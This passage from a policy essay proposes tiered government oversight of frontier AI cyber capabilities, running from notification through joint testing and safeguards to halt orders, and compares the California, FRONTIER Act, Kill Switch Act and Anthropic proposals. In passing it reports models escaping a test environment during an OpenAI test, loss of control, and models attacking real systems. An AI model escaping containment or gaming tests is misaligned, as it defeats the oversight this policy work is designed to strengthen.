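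The centres would be independent of AI developers, but not of the government. The Department of Defense would choose them, and the NSA is part of that department. They could therefore resist pressure from a company more easily than they could tell the NSA that its threshold was wrong. If a civilian agency set the threshold, the centres would have less reason to withhold criticism.

Adding an assessor also takes time, though the Federation considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts and technical staff. Under the gap formula, a 15-day assessment adds about 0.6 index points to the gap at the present pace and 2.9 at five times that pace. It would also use half of the order's 30-day window. A government that wants independent tests should therefore ask for notification a little earlier.

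The independence of private auditors depends largely on who hires them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would let developers pay their evaluators if the payment doesn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Even under that condition, an evaluator who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. California's expert panel suggested that the state consider assigning the auditors itself, which would remove that reason.

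Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, favours competition between licensed verifiers, with the government able to revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice. Competition should improve the tests, but if developers choose their own verifiers, it could also reward the least demanding ones. It would therefore work better if the state assigned verifiers to developers.

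Disagreements between the developer and the assessor also have to be settled. One workable rule is to apply the stricter result for a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, while they pool their trials, and then use the pooled result.

### What to publish

A government could keep both its threshold and its test secret, or publish the threshold and classify only the test, as export control officials do. Besides protecting a head start in cyber operations, secrecy keeps developers from learning exactly where the line is and stopping just short of it. But if the test measures the danger well, a developer that stops short has done what the government wanted, which is partly the purpose of a threshold. A government can publish the threshold and still keep the test's tasks secret, which makes it harder to train a model to do well or badly on them.

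Under full secrecy, developers have to guess what the government requires. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who now works at OpenAI, wrote in June that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model approved. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball predicted that officials would therefore answer "no" every time until a standard existed. His prediction was too pessimistic, because the government dropped its objections to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within weeks, before it had finished its framework. But it didn't publish the standard the models had met, so the next developer learned little from either case.

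The comparison with export controls is limited because the maker of an encryption product knows how long its keys are, but an AI developer can't know its model's score on a secret test. The government could use a public test as a first screen and give the classified test only to models the screen flags. De Mooy suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether the government will want a review. The government could also publish how often the two tests agree. If the screen had flagged 20 models and the classified test had confirmed 15 of them, the next developer would know roughly what to expect without seeing the classified tasks.

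De Mooy would also limit each review to five outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay to gather evidence, or restriction under a named legal authority. The agency would give written reasons and publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could proceed. This default stops officials from delaying a model by doing nothing, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through. The default suits models that the developer can withdraw later, but downloadable weights can't be withdrawn, so their release should wait for the agency's decision.

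### Responses and the law behind them

Each level also needs a response that someone has the legal power to require. In June, the Commerce Department used export control law to restrict Anthropic's models. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, explains that it is unclear whether that law applies when a foreigner uses a model on American servers, because the software never leaves the country. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the order on June 23. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with emergency powers designed for AI and proportionate remedies.

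California may act first. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and gain the power to shut down a model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design successor models. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* gives the conditions for a shutdown and reports that the legislature must approve the recommendations.

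The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu's proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Anthropic's draft would leave the decision to a judge.

| Proposal | What permits an order | Who gives it | What it can require | Limits |
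|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | State officials | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat, up to immediate shutdown | A court can suspend it; it ends when the danger has passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Secretary of Commerce | Suspending or restricting development, release or internal use | 45 days on a preliminary finding, 90 on a full one, renewable; the government must justify it at a hearing |
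| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened, such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage or loss of control | Secretary of Homeland Security | Action in proportion, from suspending accounts to shutdown | Petition within 48 hours, answer within five days, then a court |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Stopping release or use | The judge decides first |

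The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows how much the wording of a trigger matters. Nobody was hurt, so the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would probably not have applied unless officials expected something far worse to follow. The FRONTIER Act would still have required OpenAI to report the loss of control. The AI Kill Switch Act covers a model that pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, but not during "structured testing", and OpenAI was running a test. A regulator could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which the models had left. California's trigger, a "serious risk" of losing control, fits the case best.

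Most of these powers belong at the halt level. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Lieu's bill lists some intermediate measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or returning to an earlier version, but the Secretary can't order anything until an incident has happened.

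Together, the proposals contain a nearly complete sequence. The AI Incident Reporting Act, described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, would provide notification. The Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks, and their developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities as well as incidents. The FRONTIER Act would provide outside assessment, California's standards could specify safeguards, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would provide the halt. But Congress would have to change the FRONTIER Act to allow this combination, because the bill bars states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk.

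The FRONTIER Act has other gaps, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute. Verifiers must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only the largest developers, about five companies, must have a verifier. Officials who receive incident reports can't subpoena more information. They can raise the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. This last gap is serious because the emergency power doesn't cover models below the threshold, which include most of the Claude models released in 2026.

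### Limits on the pace of AI research

Automated AI research needs a different kind of response because the danger builds up over many models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published in August, gives four options for slowing American developers.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. Under the second option, companies would use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for secret work on capabilities. Officials would track progress with an index like Epoch AI's and adjust the percentages.

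The third option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. At 14 points a year, such a model would be about 10.5 points behind the newest ones. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would create a gap of only 2.3 to 3.5 points.

Under the fourth option, outside assessors would enforce a limit on risk itself, for example less than a 1% risk of an existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a total risk of 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal system if the government runs it well, but they acknowledge that it is more vulnerable to malicious or incompetent officials because risk estimates are subjective. The second or third option would be a better place to start, because an auditor can check a share of compute or the date when training ended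 much more easily.

### The case against mandatory powers

OpenAI would end the sequence at joint testing. Its proposed federal framework, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, would direct CAISI to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but "not to approve or block deployments". Ball thought this reasonable because mostly unclassified tests run by a civilian agency are less likely to turn into a licensing system. But a developer could ignore the recommendations, and officials who thought its model dangerous would then have to improvise, as they did in June.

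A government might also misuse the power to stop a model. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of slowing AI research outweigh the harm badly designed rules could do, and they want to avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to abuse. That fear has some basis, since Rasser recounts that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after the company sought limits on how customers could use its models. He adds that some people would call the June order retaliation.

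But Rasser concludes from the same events that a defined process would restrain the government more than the present arrangement does, because the government already has blunt powers. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An agency could presumably still restrict a model by giving another reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology. To prevent that, Congress would have to limit what agencies can do to a model, whatever reason they give.

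The objections are convincing against requiring every model to get permission before release, because officials get the blame for a disaster but face no consequences for a delay. They are weaker against a halt order that expires, states its reasons and must be upheld at a hearing. Anthropic's draft also requires a judge's approval in advance. That protects developers well, but a model already attacking other companies' computers could continue until the judge rules. A short provisional order with quick review afterwards seems the better compromise.

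None of this is law yet. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's co-sponsor, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats after the November elections. An AI bill would need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and about 11 Republicans in the Senate and 40 in the House to override a veto. Wiblin thinks that incident reporting and "kill switches" might attract that much support.

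### One report for several governments

Reporting is the easiest part to combine. A developer with customers in many countries could have to send different reports about the same event to half a dozen agencies. California's panel wants to cut the state's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. A developer that sent the same report to every agency within 48 hours would meet all the fixed deadlines in the EU, California and New York rules and in the congressional bills, except the 24-hour deadlines for imminent death or serious injury. The report form could include a box for each law, so that an agency can see whether the developer had to report or chose to.

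Sharing test results is harder. A country can accept another's evidence without accepting its decision. Britain, for example, could rely on an American test to establish what a model can do and still decide for itself whether British companies should have it. US and UK officials have already tested Kimi K3 together, so they can agree on a method. Rasser would build on such cooperation with a system of mutual recognition among allies.

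Secrecy is the main obstacle between the US and the EU. The European Commission can't rely on a classified score it isn't allowed to see, and as Conner pointed out, companies don't know whether the American framework lets them share models with foreign governments. Because developers mostly set their own levels under the EU's rules, even a shared result might count as crossing a threshold in one place but not the other. A public cyber test that both governments accepted would be a realistic first step.

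With China, the obstacles are political as well. The draft of the Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act grew, proposed coalitions with "like-minded governments" on AI standards and expressly excluded China, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A good hacking test reveals which weaknesses its makers know about, so neither the United States nor China will want to share its best one with the other. And because China's binding rules are mainly about content and public opinion, a European or American report on hacking would not give the Chinese regulator the information it asks for.

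Once a Chinese open-weight model is public, any government can test it without anyone's cooperation, but by then nobody can recall it.

Belfield's longer-term plan is an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would check each country's rules, and only countries that met its standard could import advanced AI chips. Belfield expects the plan to take years or decades, and says the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for compute. Algorithms have since improved so quickly that access to chips, though still important, may be a weaker incentive than it looked in 2024.

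A shared test also brings back the risk that one flaw misleads everyone. Governments could accept the shared test as a minimum and still add their own private tests.

### Rehearsing and revising

An exercise in the spring of 2026 might have prevented much of June's confusion. If officials had practised ordering a developer to shut out foreign users, they would have discovered that this amounted to a worldwide shutdown and could have prepared a narrower measure.

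California's panel comes closest to requiring a rehearsal, since it wants developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency. A full exercise would also involve the agency, the assessor, a judge and a few customers, such as a hospital that relies on the model and needs a substitute when it goes offline. Officials should time each step and put the results into the gap formula. If a review that should take 30 days takes 50, the notification level has to drop by about 0.8 index points.

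Governments can learn more from real emergencies than from exercises, but only if somebody investigates them. Under California's recommendations, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate after every shutdown order and then update its guidance. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains why such a duty belongs in a statute. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, was not established by statute, and the government dissolved it by memo in January 2025 while it was studying a breach of telephone companies. The National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress established by statute, has investigated accidents for about sixty years.

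Lieu's bill would make officials update its definitions every year. That may be too slow for cyber tests, which the leading models outgrew within months in 2026. A better rule would require a review at least once a year, and also whenever the leading models pass a test nearly every time or the measured rate of progress changes sharply.

Changes that make a rule stricter could take effect quickly. Changes that relax it should require public notice and stated reasons, and a model already under review should stay under the old wording. Otherwise a developer could ask for a looser threshold just as its own model reached the existing one.

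### A worked example for cyberattacks

The table fills in the sequence for a US developer, using the tests available in December 2026. The numbers are suggestions. The first two levels use the stricter cutoff discussed earlier, 7 successes in 50 attempts.

| Level | Indicator | Who measures | Response and deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Completes The Last Ones in at least 7 of 50 attempts | Developer | Tells the agency within 72 hours and forecasts when it will reach the next level | Nobody; the duty is automatic |
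| Joint testing | Solves Zero Energy in at least 7 of 50 attempts | Developer, then an assessor that the agency assigns | Gives access within 7 days; the assessor reports within 30 more | Nobody; the duty is automatic |
| Required safeguards | Breaks into well-defended networks with active security staff, on a classified test | Assessor | Vetted customers only, strong protection of the weights, monitored internal use | Civilian agency, with an appeal |
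| Halt | Does so reliably, and no safeguards that the assessor has tested can contain it | Assessor | Stops release, further training and ordinary internal use for up to 45 days, renewable after a hearing | Secretary of Commerce, then a court |

The tests are cheap. Fifty attempts at Zero Energy would cost about $8,400 at the price of a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra. Running them one after another would take a month, but a developer can run them at the same time.

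GPT-5.6 Sol's test results would probably have placed it at only the first level, so OpenAI could have released it without the two-week preview that the White House requested. GPT-6 Astra would have gone to joint testing. Nearly eight months separated the first reported successes on the two tests, which would have given an agency plenty of time to prepare. If progress had been five times faster, the agency would have had about seven weeks.

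Models with downloadable weights need a more cautious rule. The developer would go to joint testing unless the model had attempted The Last Ones 72 times and failed every time. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, so its release would have had to wait for joint testing if its Chinese developer had been subject to the rule.

Some events should lead straight to joint testing whatever the model's scores, including the theft of its weights, its escape from a test environment and an unauthorised attack on a real system. The discovery of a serious weakness in widely used encryption should require notice within 24 hours, even if the developer does not plan to release the model that found it.

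A developer could follow the first two levels voluntarily now. Making them compulsory, and giving the agency power over the last two, would take a new law.

### Questions for judging a system

Anyone assessing a proposed system, including this example, can start with these questions:

1. Is the gap between notification and halt long enough for the time that detection, decisions and responses have actually taken?
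2. Can a developer predict whether its model will be covered?
3. Does the system reach models that a company uses only internally, and models with downloadable weights?
4. Is the assessor independent of both the developer and the official who sets the level?
5. Whose result counts when two tests disagree?
6. Does someone have the legal power to require the response at each level?
7. Does every restriction come with reasons, an end date, conditions for lifting it and a route of appeal?
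8. Must developers report dangerous events before anyone is hurt?
9. Who can loosen a threshold, and could a developer benefit while its own model is under review?
10. When did the people involved last rehearse, and how long did they take?
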